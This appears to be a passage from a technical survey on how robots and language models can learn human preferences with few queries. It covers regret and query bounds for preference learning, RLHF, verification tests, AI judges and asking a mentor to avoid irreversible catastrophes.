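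Their algorithm keeps an estimate of the weights and updates it after each disagreement, taking shorter steps in directions it has already explored than in new ones. Earlier algorithms of this kind never restored the step length, so they had to reduce it cautiously. The new one restores it once the estimate has moved far enough from where it was when the steps were shortened.

No method can improve on the √d growth. Suppose the physician gives each of d attributes a weight of 1/√d or −1/√d, and each patient's choice depends on a single new attribute. The resident is wrong half the time and loses 2/√d on each error, so the expected loss over d patients is √d. For ten attributes, this is 3.2, compared with an upper bound of about 41.

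With a total loss of 41, at most 4,100 recommendations can each lose more than 0.01. The total doesn't limit the number of smaller errors, and Sakaue doesn't claim that suboptimal recommendations ever stop. The physician also gives the answer for every patient, so the bound doesn't limit the demand on the expert's time. Regret increases if the expert sometimes chooses badly. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gives a bound of order d ln T + √(Δ d ln T), where Δ is the total loss in the expert's own choices.

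### One house and single trajectories

A robot that must stay in one house but can set the task rewards has partial control over task design. It can't learn the reward for a state that takes up the same share of its time under every policy, like the charging dock described earlier. The same holds for any combination of states whose total share is the same under every policy.

Amin and colleagues measure how far a house is from this situation with a quantity they call the spread. It is small if there is some direction of reward in which the available policies barely differ, and zero if they don't differ at all. With K policies and a positive spread, the robot can find θ to within

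ε √((K − 1)/2) / spread

after a number of tasks of order d² log(d/ε).

In a house with a hall, a kitchen and a bedroom, three policies that each spend all their time in a different room have a spread of 0.58, and the formula guarantees accuracy to within 1.7ε. If the robot can spend at most 1% of its time in the bedroom and must wait in the hall for the rest, the spread falls to 0.007 and the guarantee weakens to 141ε. This happens because the owner corrects the robot only if it loses more than ε, and an error of 100ε about the bedroom reduces the robot's reward by only ε when it spends 1% of its time there.

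In the proof, the robot sets the task reward to the negative of its estimate. All policies then look equally good to it, so any preference the owner shows must come from an error in the estimate. The proof also assumes that the robot breaks the tie in favour of a policy she dislikes enough to correct. The robot can't do this deliberately because it doesn't know which policy that is.

All of these results assume that a demonstration reveals the exact share of time spent in each state. A real owner shows the robot a single trajectory, which depends partly on chance. For this case, Amin and colleagues have the owner watch the robot and step in when it takes an action that is worse than the best one by more than ε. She then demonstrates from the state where it went wrong, because a demonstration from the beginning might never reach that state.

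The robot averages a batch of corrections and then cuts its ellipsoid once, instead of cutting after each correction. The average over n trajectories has an error of order 1/√n, and the cut is safe only if that error is smaller than about ε, so each batch needs on the order of 1/ε² corrections. The total number of mistakes is then of order d²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, the factor 1/ε² is 10,000, so high accuracy now takes many corrections.

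### The fewest demonstrations a teacher could give

The bounds so far are for the worst case. A designer may want to know how few demonstrations could be enough for a particular house and owner. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, approach this through a teacher who knows the reward, as in the definition of the teaching dimension. A robot that chooses its own queries can't do better than one whose teacher chooses the best queries for it.

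Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the owner takes action a in a state where she could have taken b, then a must be at least as good as b under her weights. This rules out the weights on one side of a plane. Her whole policy gives one such constraint for each alternative in each state, although many follow from the others. The weights that satisfy all the constraints are those under which her policy is optimal, so a robot that knows the constraints can behave well in this house without identifying the reward.

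Each demonstration provides some of the constraints, and the teacher needs the smallest set of demonstrations that provides them all, which is the set cover problem in computer science. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), computes the constraints, removes the redundant ones, and then repeatedly picks the demonstration that provides the most missing constraints. In a grid of six squares, one of them grey, a single demonstration can be enough. It starts in a corner from which the shortest path home crosses the grey square, but takes a longer path around it. A demonstration from another square leaves open the possibility that grey and white are equally bad.

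An earlier method picked demonstrations that shrink the volume of possible weights, and stopped when the estimated volume couldn't fall further. On 20 random grids with eight features, it chose between 5 and 8 state–action pairs on average, and a robot that learned from them acted wrongly in 19% to 31% of states. SCOT chose 17, and the robot acted wrongly in 0.7% of states. The earlier method stops too soon partly because two equally good actions in the same state force some combination of the weights to be zero. The set of possible weights is then flat and has no volume, even if it still contains many different rewards.

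Brown and Niekum use SCOT as a benchmark for robots that choose their own queries. On 100 random grids with ten features, asking about the state where the owner's action was most uncertain eventually did no better than asking at random. Asking where the robot risked the largest loss came close to SCOT. The benchmark is approximate because SCOT picks demonstrations greedily, so the smallest possible set may be smaller than the one it finds.

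A robot without a teacher also has to decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) has the robot draw many rewards from its posterior and calculate how much its policy would lose under each. It stops asking when, for example, the loss is small enough under 95% of them. In a grid of 25 squares, this bound on the loss came close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

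### Checking a robot instead of teaching it

Checking what a robot has learned can take far fewer queries than teaching it. In version B of the cleaning problem, a robot may need to ask seven questions to find the object its owner wants to keep, but she can check whether it is right by asking it once which object it would keep. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) proves that in some conditions a tester needs only two queries, regardless of the number of states or the accuracy she requires.

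The tester scales her rewards so that the best state has 1 and the worst has 0. She then builds two environments in which the robot, in each of the remaining states, can either stay there permanently or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst with probability 1 − α. If a state has a reward of 0.6, she would be indifferent between staying and gambling at α = 0.6. In the first environment, she sets α slightly below her own reward for each state, so a robot that shares her values should always stay. In the second, she sets it slightly above, so the robot should always gamble.

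If the robot does both, its scaled reward for every state must lie between the two values of α. The margin on each side is ε(1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.01, so she tests the state worth 0.6 at 59% and 61%. An error of at most 0.01 per step adds up to at most 0.1 over the discounted future. The robot may overrate its own policy and underrate the best one, each by up to 0.1, so it loses at most 0.2 in any environment with the same states.

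Each query covers every state at once, as in the binary search. In that search, the robot has to keep halving a range because it doesn't know where the reward lies within it. The tester already knows the right value and so only has to check a narrow range around it.

The result has demanding conditions:

- The tester must know her own reward for every state as a number.
- She must be able to build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in it.
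- The robot must act optimally for one fixed reward, in the test and afterwards.
- The robot's reward must depend on the same states as hers.

The proof also divides by the range of the robot's rewards, so it excludes a robot that is indifferent to everything. Such a robot could pass by chance. The margin shrinks as γ approaches 1, so the tester has to set it for the most far-sighted case she wants to cover. A robot that fails may still be good enough, for example if it is wrong about a single state by slightly more than the margin.

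If the tester cares about only one environment, she doesn't need to build others. Brown and colleagues assume that her reward and the robot's are weighted sums of the same k features, and use constraints like those in SCOT. The constraints must now hold strictly, because a robot with a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the non-strict versions but might do anything. The number of queries depends on what the tester can ask the robot.

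| What the tester can ask for | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k |
| Its estimates of long-term value | At most k(m + 1), where m is the largest number of states that can follow one action |
| Its preferences between trajectories | A number that grows logarithmically with the accuracy required |
| Single actions, with no assumption that the robot is rational | No finite number gives certainty |

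The last row shows how much depends on rationality. A robot that chooses at random and picks a good action half the time passes a test of ten actions about once in a thousand attempts, and a longer test even less often.

Most owners can't write down their reward, so the first condition of the two-query test will often fail. Brown and colleagues therefore also try learning the tester's reward from her comparisons and building a test from those comparisons. In a driving simulation with an artificial tester, one test with perfect accuracy needed only six questions, but these came from 100 comparisons that the tester had already answered. Learning the reward still takes many queries, but using the same short test on many robots reduces the number of queries per robot. In a small pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was right 72% of the time.

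## The price of asking against the cost of acting wrongly

To add the owner's time to the robot's regret, somebody has to express the burden of answering a question in the same units as the reward. The owner might decide, for example, that answering one question is as bad as ten days of slightly worse cleaning.

### One choice and a price per question

Suppose the robot has two equally likely hypotheses, that its owner prefers quick cleans or that she prefers thorough ones. Before it starts work, the robot asks her n times which she prefers, and she answers correctly with probability 1/2 + ε each time. It then follows the majority of her answers for T rounds. The robot loses c for each question, and it loses Δ in every round if it has picked the wrong kind of clean.

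After n independent answers, the chance that the robot picks wrongly is at most ½·exp(−nC), where C = −½·ln(1 − 4ε²). For the best possible guess, this chance is half the sum, over all sequences of answers, of the smaller of the sequence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. The smaller of two probabilities is at most the square root of their product. For a single answer, these square roots sum to 2√((1/2 + ε)(1/2 − ε)) = √(1 − 4ε²), so for n independent answers they sum to the nth power of this, which is exp(−nC).

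If we treat this bound on the error as the error itself, the expected total cost is

c·n + ½·T·Δ·exp(−nC).

The first term grows with every question and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest at n = ln(TΔC/(2c))/C, or at n = 0 if TΔC is less than 2c.

Let T be 10,000, Δ be 0.1 and c be 1. A robot that guesses without asking has an expected loss of 500. If the owner is right 60% of the time, C is 0.0204 and the formula gives about 114 questions. Asking them reduces the reward by 114 and leaves an expected loss of 49 from acting wrongly, for a total of 163. Ten times as many rounds would add only another 113 questions, because the number of questions grows with the logarithm of T.

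If she is right 52% of the time, C falls to 0.0008. The first question then adds 1 to the first term and lowers the second by only 0.4, so by this formula the robot should not ask at all.

That recommendation is wrong because the bound is loose when n is small. One answer that is right 52% of the time lowers the chance of an error from 50% to 48%, while the bound falls only to 49.96%, so the answer is worth 20, not the 0.4 that the bound implies. Based on the actual error, the robot should ask about 58 questions, which reduces the expected total from 500 to about 438. The first question is worth asking as long as she is right more than 50.1% of the time. For the owner who is right 60% of the time, the best number is about 75 instead of 114, and the total falls from 163 to about 114.

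The robot does better still if it can stop early. If it asks until one answer leads by 11, it needs about 54 questions on average, and the total falls to about 65.

All of this assumes that a wrong round costs Δ and nothing more, which isn't true of mistakes that cannot be undone.

### The worst gap

The robot in this example knew how much was at stake and how reliable the owner was. In practice it may know neither, and the two are often linked. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the values an owner places on two cleans differ by a small amount Δ, she picks the better one with probability of about 1/2 + Δ/4. When Δ is small, choosing the worse clean does little harm, but each of her answers also provides little information, so the robot needs on the order of 1/Δ² answers to find out which clean is better.

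So, leaving constants aside, the robot can pay c/Δ² to find out, or it can guess and lose about TΔ. Finding out is cheap when the gap is large, and guessing is cheap when it is small. The most expensive gap is the one at which both cost the same:

c/Δ² = TΔ, so Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), and the cost is c^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

With c = 1 and T = 10,000, the gap is 0.046 and the cost is about 464. No method's worst-case cost can grow more slowly. A robot that asks far fewer than 1/Δ² questions is wrong almost half the time under at least one of the hypotheses, even if it knows Δ.

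The robot can reach this rate without knowing the gap by asking n questions and following the majority. If the gap is much larger than 1/√n, the majority is nearly always right. If the gap is smaller, a wrong choice loses at most about T/√n. The total loss is of order cn + T/√n, and setting n = (T/c)^(2/3) makes both terms equal to c^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

Worst-case regret is much lower when feedback is free. Suppose the robot sees a free, noisy measure of how well each clean went. It still needs about 1/Δ² observations, but it loses at most Δ on each by trying the worse clean, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. It can't lose more than TΔ either way. The worst gap is now 1/√T, and the regret is of order √T, or 100 for 10,000 rounds. A question's price stays at c however small the gap is, while the loss from a free observation shrinks with the gap. If the robot can ask at most once per round, the paid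 and free regret rates are equal at c = 1/√T. For 10,000 rounds that is 0.01, and lowering the price further makes little difference.

Researchers have studied this trade-off under several names. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) analysed label-efficient prediction, in which a learner may see only m of the T outcomes. Its regret is of order T/√m, ignoring a factor that depends on the number of options, and adding a price for each label gives the sum above. In *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014), Seldin and colleagues let an agent pay to see the reward of any option. They proved upper and lower bounds that both grow as c^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. In *Active Reinforcement Learning: Observing Rewards at a Cost* (2020), Krueger and colleagues let the agent decide each time whether to pay to see the reward it has just earned.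 They tested heuristics because computing the exact value of an observation is intractable even for bandits.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

A robot that learns a whole policy faces many such choices at once, and each answer may affect several of them. It also has to explore, because it can't show the overseer a recording of behaviour it has never produced. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), separates exploring from asking. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm explores, and an interface between it and the overseer supplies its rewards.

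The interface keeps a set of plausible reward functions and one fixed trajectory τ₀ for comparison. When the learning algorithm wants to know the return of a trajectory τ, the interface checks how far the plausible rewards disagree about the difference between τ and τ₀. If they nearly agree, it returns the value that one of them gives, and nobody has to answer anything. Otherwise it asks the overseer to compare τ with τ₀ many times. If she prefers τ 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The interface returns this number and discards the rewards that don't fit it. (Measuring every return against τ₀ adds the same constant to all of them, which is harmless when all trajectories have the same length.)

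Wang and colleagues prove that the learning algorithm needs no more experience than it would with real rewards. The number of comparisons is of order

d² / (s²g²),

apart from logarithmic factors. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, d is roughly the number of features, and g is the error in the rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate. The smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in return into a probability is s. About d trajectories are new enough to trigger questions, and each needs about d/(s²g²) answers.

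The number of questions doesn't depend on how many trajectories the learning algorithm tries. If the overseer had to judge every trajectory, her work would grow as the algorithm tried more of them. The designer could instead learn the whole reward function before training starts. But unless a good set of recordings already exists, collecting one is an exploration problem at least as hard as the reinforcement learning.

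A small slope can make the count enormous. For the Bradley–Terry model, the slope at a difference of x is 1/(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which is 0.20 when returns differ by 1 and 0.000045 when they differ by 10. With d = 10 and g = 0.1, the expression is about 260,000 in the first case and nearly 5 trillion in the second. Comparisons provide little information about large differences in reward, and this method compares everything with a single trajectory that may be far worse than the rest.

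This is an upper bound for one method, so another might do better. But some of the assumptions behind it are necessary for every method. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve is unknown, the optimal policy can be impossible to determine, even if there are only two candidates. The same can happen if the curve has flat parts, as it does for the owner whose error-free answers left the robot unsure whether to dust the vase.

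### Asking only when plausible rewards disagree

The interface is designed to find a good final policy and does not account for losses during learning. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) bounds the regret and the number of queries together. In each round, the agent produces two trajectories and decides whether to ask the overseer to compare them.

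To decide whether to ask, the agent first finds the reward function that best fits the answers so far. It then draws random pairs of reward functions from around this estimate, spreading them more widely in directions where it has little data. For each pair, it calculates the difference in return between the trajectories under each function, then how far apart those two differences are. It asks only if the average gap exceeds a threshold η. Suppose η is 0.3. If the thorough clean's return is 1.3 higher under one function and 1.1 higher under the other, the gap is only 0.2, and if most pairs are like this, the agent doesn't ask. If its return is 0.4 higher under one and 0.2 lower under the other, the gap is 0.6, and if most pairs are like this, the agent asks.

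The random draws also make the agent explore, because it plans its next policy with a sampled reward function. Earlier methods with similar guarantees searched over all plausible policies, which is intractable even in small environments.

For environments in which both the rewards and the transitions are linear in d known features, Wu and Sun prove that the regret is of order

ηT√d + √T·d³H^(5/2)·G + d^(17/2)·H^(11/2)·G³,

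and that the number of queries is of order d⁴G⁴/η², both up to logarithmic factors. H is the length of a trajectory. G² is 1/s plus the square of a bound on the size of the reward weights. The first term of the regret is the price of leaving disagreements smaller than η unresolved.

The next table shows the tradeoff between regret and queries at different thresholds over a million rounds. It includes only the dependence on T, and the last column adds the two, counting each query as one unit of regret.

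| Threshold η | Regret | Queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(−1/2) = 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| T^(−1/3) = 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| T^(−1/4) = 0.032 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 33,000 |

The middle row has the T^(2/3) rate from the single choice between two cleans. In general, a threshold of T^(−b) gives regret of order T^(1−b) and requires order T^(2b) queries, for any b up to 1/2. No method can improve on this tradeoff. Wu and Sun cite a theorem by Sekhari and colleagues that any algorithm with regret of at most order T^(1−b) must make at least order T^(2b) queries on some problem. The theorem is about agents that make a single choice per round, but it also covers agents that produce trajectories because the first kind is a special case of the second.

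Wu and Sun's result establishes how regret and the number of questions grow with T, but the table doesn't forecast either for a particular robot, so a designer can't use it to set a budget. With ten features, d^(17/2) alone is over 300 million, which makes the last term of the regret bound larger than anything the robot could lose in a million rounds. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose.

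They also have a version for nonlinear rewards, in which the agent draws its reward function from a posterior. Its regret and query bounds are averages over the prior, so they are no guarantee for an owner whose wishes are very unlikely under that prior.

### Choosing a batch of comparisons

Wu and Sun's agent decides whether to ask about each comparison in turn, so the overseer has to be available throughout. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025), the agent first collects pairs of trajectories and then asks about them in batches.

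Before it sees any answers, the robot calculates how much it would learn from comparing a set of pairs. Each comparison would narrow the ellipsoid of plausible rewards along the difference between the two trajectories' features. The robot stops collecting pairs when those collected since the last batch would together shrink the ellipsoid by a set factor. It then selects the pair that would shrink the ellipsoid most, then the best pair given that one, and so on, a method statisticians call D-optimal experimental design. It can select a pair more than once if repeating it is more useful than asking about another. The robot stops selecting once its list is as informative as asking about every collected pair once.

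The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. With ten features, 10,000 rounds, a factor that doubles the relevant determinant, and the other constants set to 1, the bound is about 100 batches. The overseer can answer all the questions in a batch in one sitting, or several people can share them.

The regret is at most of order √(d³T/s), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. According to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, the leading term of their bound grows as d^(3/2), while that of Wu and Sun's grows as d³. With ten features, these factors are about 32 and 1,000. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' method also works in any environment where an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find a near-optimal policy for a known reward. A variant that ignores losses during learning finds a policy within a of the best after about d³/(s·a²) rounds,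 with one comparison per round.

None of this reduces the number of queries in the worst case. Sekhari and colleagues proved that an agent that wants regret of order √T still needs a number of queries proportional to T on some problems. The savings depend on how many of the collected pairs are redundant. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the version with selected queries reached the highest performance with far fewer comparisons than the versions without. But a program generated the preferences from the task's own reward function, so the feedback model was guaranteed to be correct.

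### Optimism that compares the wrong options

Many algorithms explore optimistically. Among the rewards that fit the data, the agent acts on one under which it expects to do well. If an untried option turns out to be bad, the agent has at least learned something about it. This reasoning can fail when the agent learns from comparisons, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows for several methods designed for language models.

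A language model usually starts from a reference policy, π_ref, trained on human-written answers. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference, which keeps the model from straying too far. The best policy for a reward r chooses answer a with probability proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β). When β is small, even modest differences in reward change these probabilities greatly.

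In an example with three possible answers, answer 0 has a true reward of 1, answers 1 and 2 have a reward of 0, and the reference policy chooses each equally often. An algorithm called VPO draws two answers from its current policy in each round and has the overseer compare them. With probability 4/9, neither answer in the first round is answer 0. The algorithm then has no evidence on how answers 1 and 2 compare with answer 0, and because it is optimistic, it rates at least one of them far higher. From then on it almost always draws answers 1 and 2. Comparing these with each other gives no evidence on how either compares with answer 0, so the optimistic rating remains.

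Li and Yan prove that if r_max/β is at least 3, where r_max is the largest reward the algorithm allows for, then with probability at least 16%, VPO falls short of the best policy by at least 1/2 in every round after the first, up to round ½·exp(r_max/β). With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 11,000 rounds. With β = 0.02, which Li and Yan give as about the best value for the language model InstructGPT, it is over 10²¹.

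One remedy, used by two other algorithms, XPO and SELM, is to compare a new answer with one from the reference policy. This fails in a different way when the reference policy is poor. Suppose it nearly always gives an answer with reward 0, while two rare answers have rewards of r_max and r_max − 2. Either rare answer beats the usual one almost every time, so the comparisons don't show which rare answer is better. Li and Yan again prove that the agent can stay suboptimal for a number of rounds exponential in r_max if the reference policy is poor enough.

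These lower bounds apply only to algorithms that choose comparisons in these two ways. Li and Yan's own algorithm compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. As the policies improve, it compares good answers with each other, so the overseer's choice is less predictable and therefore more informative. Wu and Sun's agent and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' agent also use an earlier policy for comparison. Wu and Sun do this because two trajectories from the same policy become too similar as the policy becomes more deterministic.

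The regret of the new algorithm is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and depends only polynomially on every other quantity, including r_max. The exponent is 1/2 for β = 0, about 0.505 for β = 0.02, and 2/3 for β = 1. The regret bounds of the other two groups grow as √T, but they contain the slope s, and 1/s grows exponentially with the range of the returns. Li and Yan conjecture that an algorithm can avoid such exponential factors only if its regret grows faster with T. They prove their result for a fixed list of answers to a single prompt. Their algorithm also asks the overseer for a comparison in every round, so at a fixed price per query its total cost grows in proportion to T.

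### Rewards for whole answers

In mathematics and programming, developers often train language models with a checker that accepts or rejects a finished answer. Each check is one reward query. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) ask how many checks a developer needs to improve an existing model (the base model).

They assume that every prompt has exactly one correct answer, a string of L tokens (words or parts of words) with k choices for each. Finding it among the k^L possible strings is version B of the cleaning problem, with strings in place of the objects on the shelf. With k = 10 and L = 20, there are 10²⁰ possible strings. The base model's guesses shorten the search. If it gives the correct answer 1% of the time, the developer finds it after about 100 checks on average.

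The deciding factor is how well the base model does on its worst prompts. For a desired final error rate a, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile Q(a) as the level that the base model's chance of a correct answer exceeds on all but a share a of prompts. If the model has at least a 1% chance of answering correctly on 95% of prompts and almost no chance on the rest, Q(5%) is at least 0.01, but Q(1%) may be as small as k^(−L).

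They prove that in the worst case any method needs at least on the order of

1 / (γ²·Q(a))

checks, up to logarithmic factors, and at least 1/(γ²a) different prompts. The margin γ measures how clearly the correct token stands out from the others at each step under the best possible weights. Apart from the factor 1/γ², the number of checks is about 100 for an error rate of 5% in this example, but up to 10²⁰ for an error rate of 1%. The bound holds for every method that uses the base model and the checker, so no better training algorithm can remove it.

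A variant of policy gradient, the standard training method, nearly matches the bound. For each prompt, it first draws an answer from the model being trained. If that answer is wrong, it draws more, half from the base model and half at random, until the checker accepts one or it reaches a limit. It then trains on any accepted answer. This takes on the order of (1/Q(a) + 1/a)/γ² checks in total. If the developer can check only one answer per prompt, every method needs about 1/(Q(a)·a·γ²) checks in the worst case. With Q(a) = 0.01 and a = 5%, these come to 120/γ² and 2,000/γ², so retrying the prompts where the model fails takes far fewer checks than moving on after each attempt.

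More pre-training doesn't solve the problem. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that with fewer than about 1/(γ²a) worked examples, any pre-training method can produce a base model whose quantile Q(a) is no better than random guessing. With many more examples, ordinary pre-training already reaches an error rate of about a, which leaves little for the checks to improve.

A better kind of query does get around it. Suppose the checker can report after each token whether the answer is correct so far. The developer can then find the right string one token at a time, with at most k tries for each, so at most 200 tries replace 10²⁰. The proof gives a worst-case total of order (Lk + 1/a)/γ² checks, and fewer if the base model predicts the next token well. This is the same gain as moving from version B to version A.

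In one of their simulations, with strings of 128 tokens, the base model had almost no chance on 4 of 32 groups of prompts. Training with checks on each token improved results on these four groups, but training with checks on finished answers never did. They also tested a real model, Qwen3-8B, on 500 mathematics problems before and after its developers trained it for reasoning. The trained version did better on most problems, but neither version solved the hardest ones. With 64 attempts per problem, a small chance of success is hard to distinguish from none.

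The theory covers models in which training adjusts only a final linear layer, and problems with a single correct answer. Real problems often have many correct answers, which makes guessing easier. The theory also assumes that the checker is right about every partial answer, which is a strong assumption, particularly if a person has to read each one.

### Replacing some of the owner's answers

An AI judge can also reduce the cost of asking. Ham and colleagues derive a lower bound for tests with both AI and human labels, and the bound depends on how much information each kind of label provides per unit of cost.

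Suppose the owner wants to know whether she would accept 90% or only 80% of the robot's cleaning jobs. Her verdict on a job is always right and costs 1. An AI judge agrees with her 85% of the time, whether or not the job is acceptable, and costs 0.3. If the true share is 90%, the KL divergence between the two hypotheses is 0.0367 per human verdict. The AI judge accepts 78% of jobs under the 90% hypothesis and 71% under the 80% hypothesis, so the divergence is 0.0126 per AI verdict.

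The owner can also check a job after the AI judge has scored it. How much information her verdict adds depends on the score. If the judge accepted the job, she almost certainly would too, and her verdict adds only 0.008. If the judge rejected it, she would overrule the judge 61% of the time under the first hypothesis and 41% under the second, and her verdict adds 0.081. That is more than twice the information in her verdict on a job that nobody has scored. Once she has given her verdict, an AI score adds no information.

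The two-hypothesis bound then gives the minimum expected cost of each approach. The table uses an error rate of 1% and a true share of 90%, the more expensive case. It leaves out the cost of collecting the jobs.

| Approach | AI scores | Human verdicts | Least cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | 0 | 123 | 123 |
| AI scores only | 358 | 0 | 107 |
| AI scores, with a human verdict on each rejected job | 148 | 33 | 77 |

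The mixed approach costs 28% less than the cheaper of the other two. If an AI score cost 0.1 instead of 0.3, using only AI scores would be cheapest, at about 36, compared with about 48 for the mixed approach.

Ham and colleagues add a second requirement because, in their setting, the tester chooses the number of jobs in advance. The collection must be at least as large as a fixed-size test would need if every true verdict were already known. In this example that is roughly 265 jobs. An average run of the mixed approach examines only about 150 of them, but unlucky runs need more.

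The bound applies to every policy that meets the required error rates, including policies that change their mix as evidence comes in. But it assumes that the owner's verdicts are always right, that the jobs are independent, and that the tester knows how often the AI judge errs. A tester who doesn't know the judge's error rates has to start with a pilot sample in which the owner and the judge label the same jobs. Ham and colleagues show that if the pilot is informative enough, the test that follows costs about as much as it would if the error rates had been known. The pilot must also resemble the jobs that come later. Ham and colleagues cite a study of 11 AI safety judges, which found that apologetic or wordy phrasing can substantially change their verdicts, so a judge's error rate may shift when the robot changes how it writes its reports.

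## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

The calculations in the last section gave the robot a fixed penalty for each round of bad cleaning, so it could make up for an early mistake by working well afterwards. It could not make up for a mistake such as burning the house down. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a "trap" if the agent has lost value there that it can never get back. Suppose that in one world, action a earns a reward of 1 in every round, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by trying an action, which may lead it into the trap. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it expects to lose half of all the reward it could have earned, and any other rule does at least as badly in one of the two worlds.

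Most regret bounds rule this problem out by assumption. Some assume that the agent can always get back from any state to any other, or that somebody resets it at regular intervals. Others compare the agent with the best policy from its current state, so an agent in a trap counts as a success because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy points out that algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. Low average regret doesn't protect against traps either. A thousand mistakes in a million rounds is acceptable for a robot whose mistakes leave dust on a shelf, but not for one that hands out medicine.

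A robot can learn from a mentor what it would otherwise learn only by making an irreversible mistake. In the models below, a query passes the decision to the mentor, who acts while the robot watches. Cohen and Hutter (2020) note in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a mentor who instead watches the robot and steps in when she sees danger may not recognise a sequence of actions that ends in disaster, even if she would never have taken it herself.

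The robot still has to decide when to ask. In Christiano's example of the N occasions, it had to ask nearly every time, because each answer ruled out only one hypothesis. To ask less often, it needs a way to apply what it learns in one situation to others.

### Scoring survival instead of reward

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) ignore ordinary reward and consider only whether the agent avoids catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x, which is a list of n numbers, and either takes an action or asks the mentor. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance that taking action y on input x avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet.

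The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs. If a robot has a payoff of 0.999 in every round, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000. Regret compares this product with the mentor's:

regret = ln(product of the mentor's payoffs) − ln(product of the agent's payoffs).

If the mentor has a 0.99 probability of succeeding and the agent has a 0.90 probability, the regret is ln(0.99/0.90), about 0.095. The logarithms matter when the mentor is also likely to fail. If her chance of success is 2% and the agent's is 0.1%, the two differ by less than two percentage points, but the regret is about 3.

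The goal is also stricter than in ordinary online learning, where the average regret per round should approach zero. Here the total regret should approach zero as T grows. Although total regret is a sum of losses, it can shrink because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful from the first round when T is larger. The number of queries should grow more slowly than T, so that the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help also falls to zero.

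The agent never sees the payoffs. For example, a robot that gives the owner's father a tablet finds out whether he survives, but not how likely he was to survive. The agent learns only which action the mentor takes for which input, and doesn't try to work out the reward function.

To use these answers elsewhere, Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

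|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe as doing what she would do in this one. Suppose the robot measures the father's blood pressure on a scale from 0 to 1, L is 1, and the mentor gave a tablet at 0.501. Giving one at 0.500 then adds at most 0.001 to the risk, compared with her own choice.

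Local generalization can fail when a decision has a sharp cut-off. In Plaut and colleagues' X-ray example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry much the same risk. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for size in millimetres, and a suitable scale would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or construct that scale itself, but it must be given the distance from a new input to the nearest relevant old one. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, no algorithm can guarantee avoiding catastrophe with few queries, even for kinds of mentor that are easy to learn from.

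### Why occasional questions are not enough in general

Local generalization alone isn't enough either. Let Q be the expected number of queries in the worst case. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm for which Q grows more slowly than T has a worst-case regret of at least order

L √(T / (Q + 1)),

which grows without limit. They also prove a corollary about a mentor who never causes a catastrophe. The agent's worst-case chance of avoiding one still tends to zero as T grows.

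The proof divides the range of inputs from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe throughout. The other action is safe at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where its payoff is 1 − L/(2f). Because both actions are safe at the edges, the action that is safe throughout can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

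In a section where it has never asked, the agent can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time. A wrong action adds L/(4f) to the risk on average. If the agent asks in only a few of the sections, it makes about T/2 wrong choices, and the regret is about

(T/2) × L/(4f) = LT/(8f).

Plaut and colleagues set the number of sections to f = √(QT), which is between the number of queries, Q, and the number of rounds, T. The agent could ask about every section if there were fewer sections than queries, but with as many sections as rounds, each wrong choice does so little harm that the regret stays at L/8 however long the agent runs.

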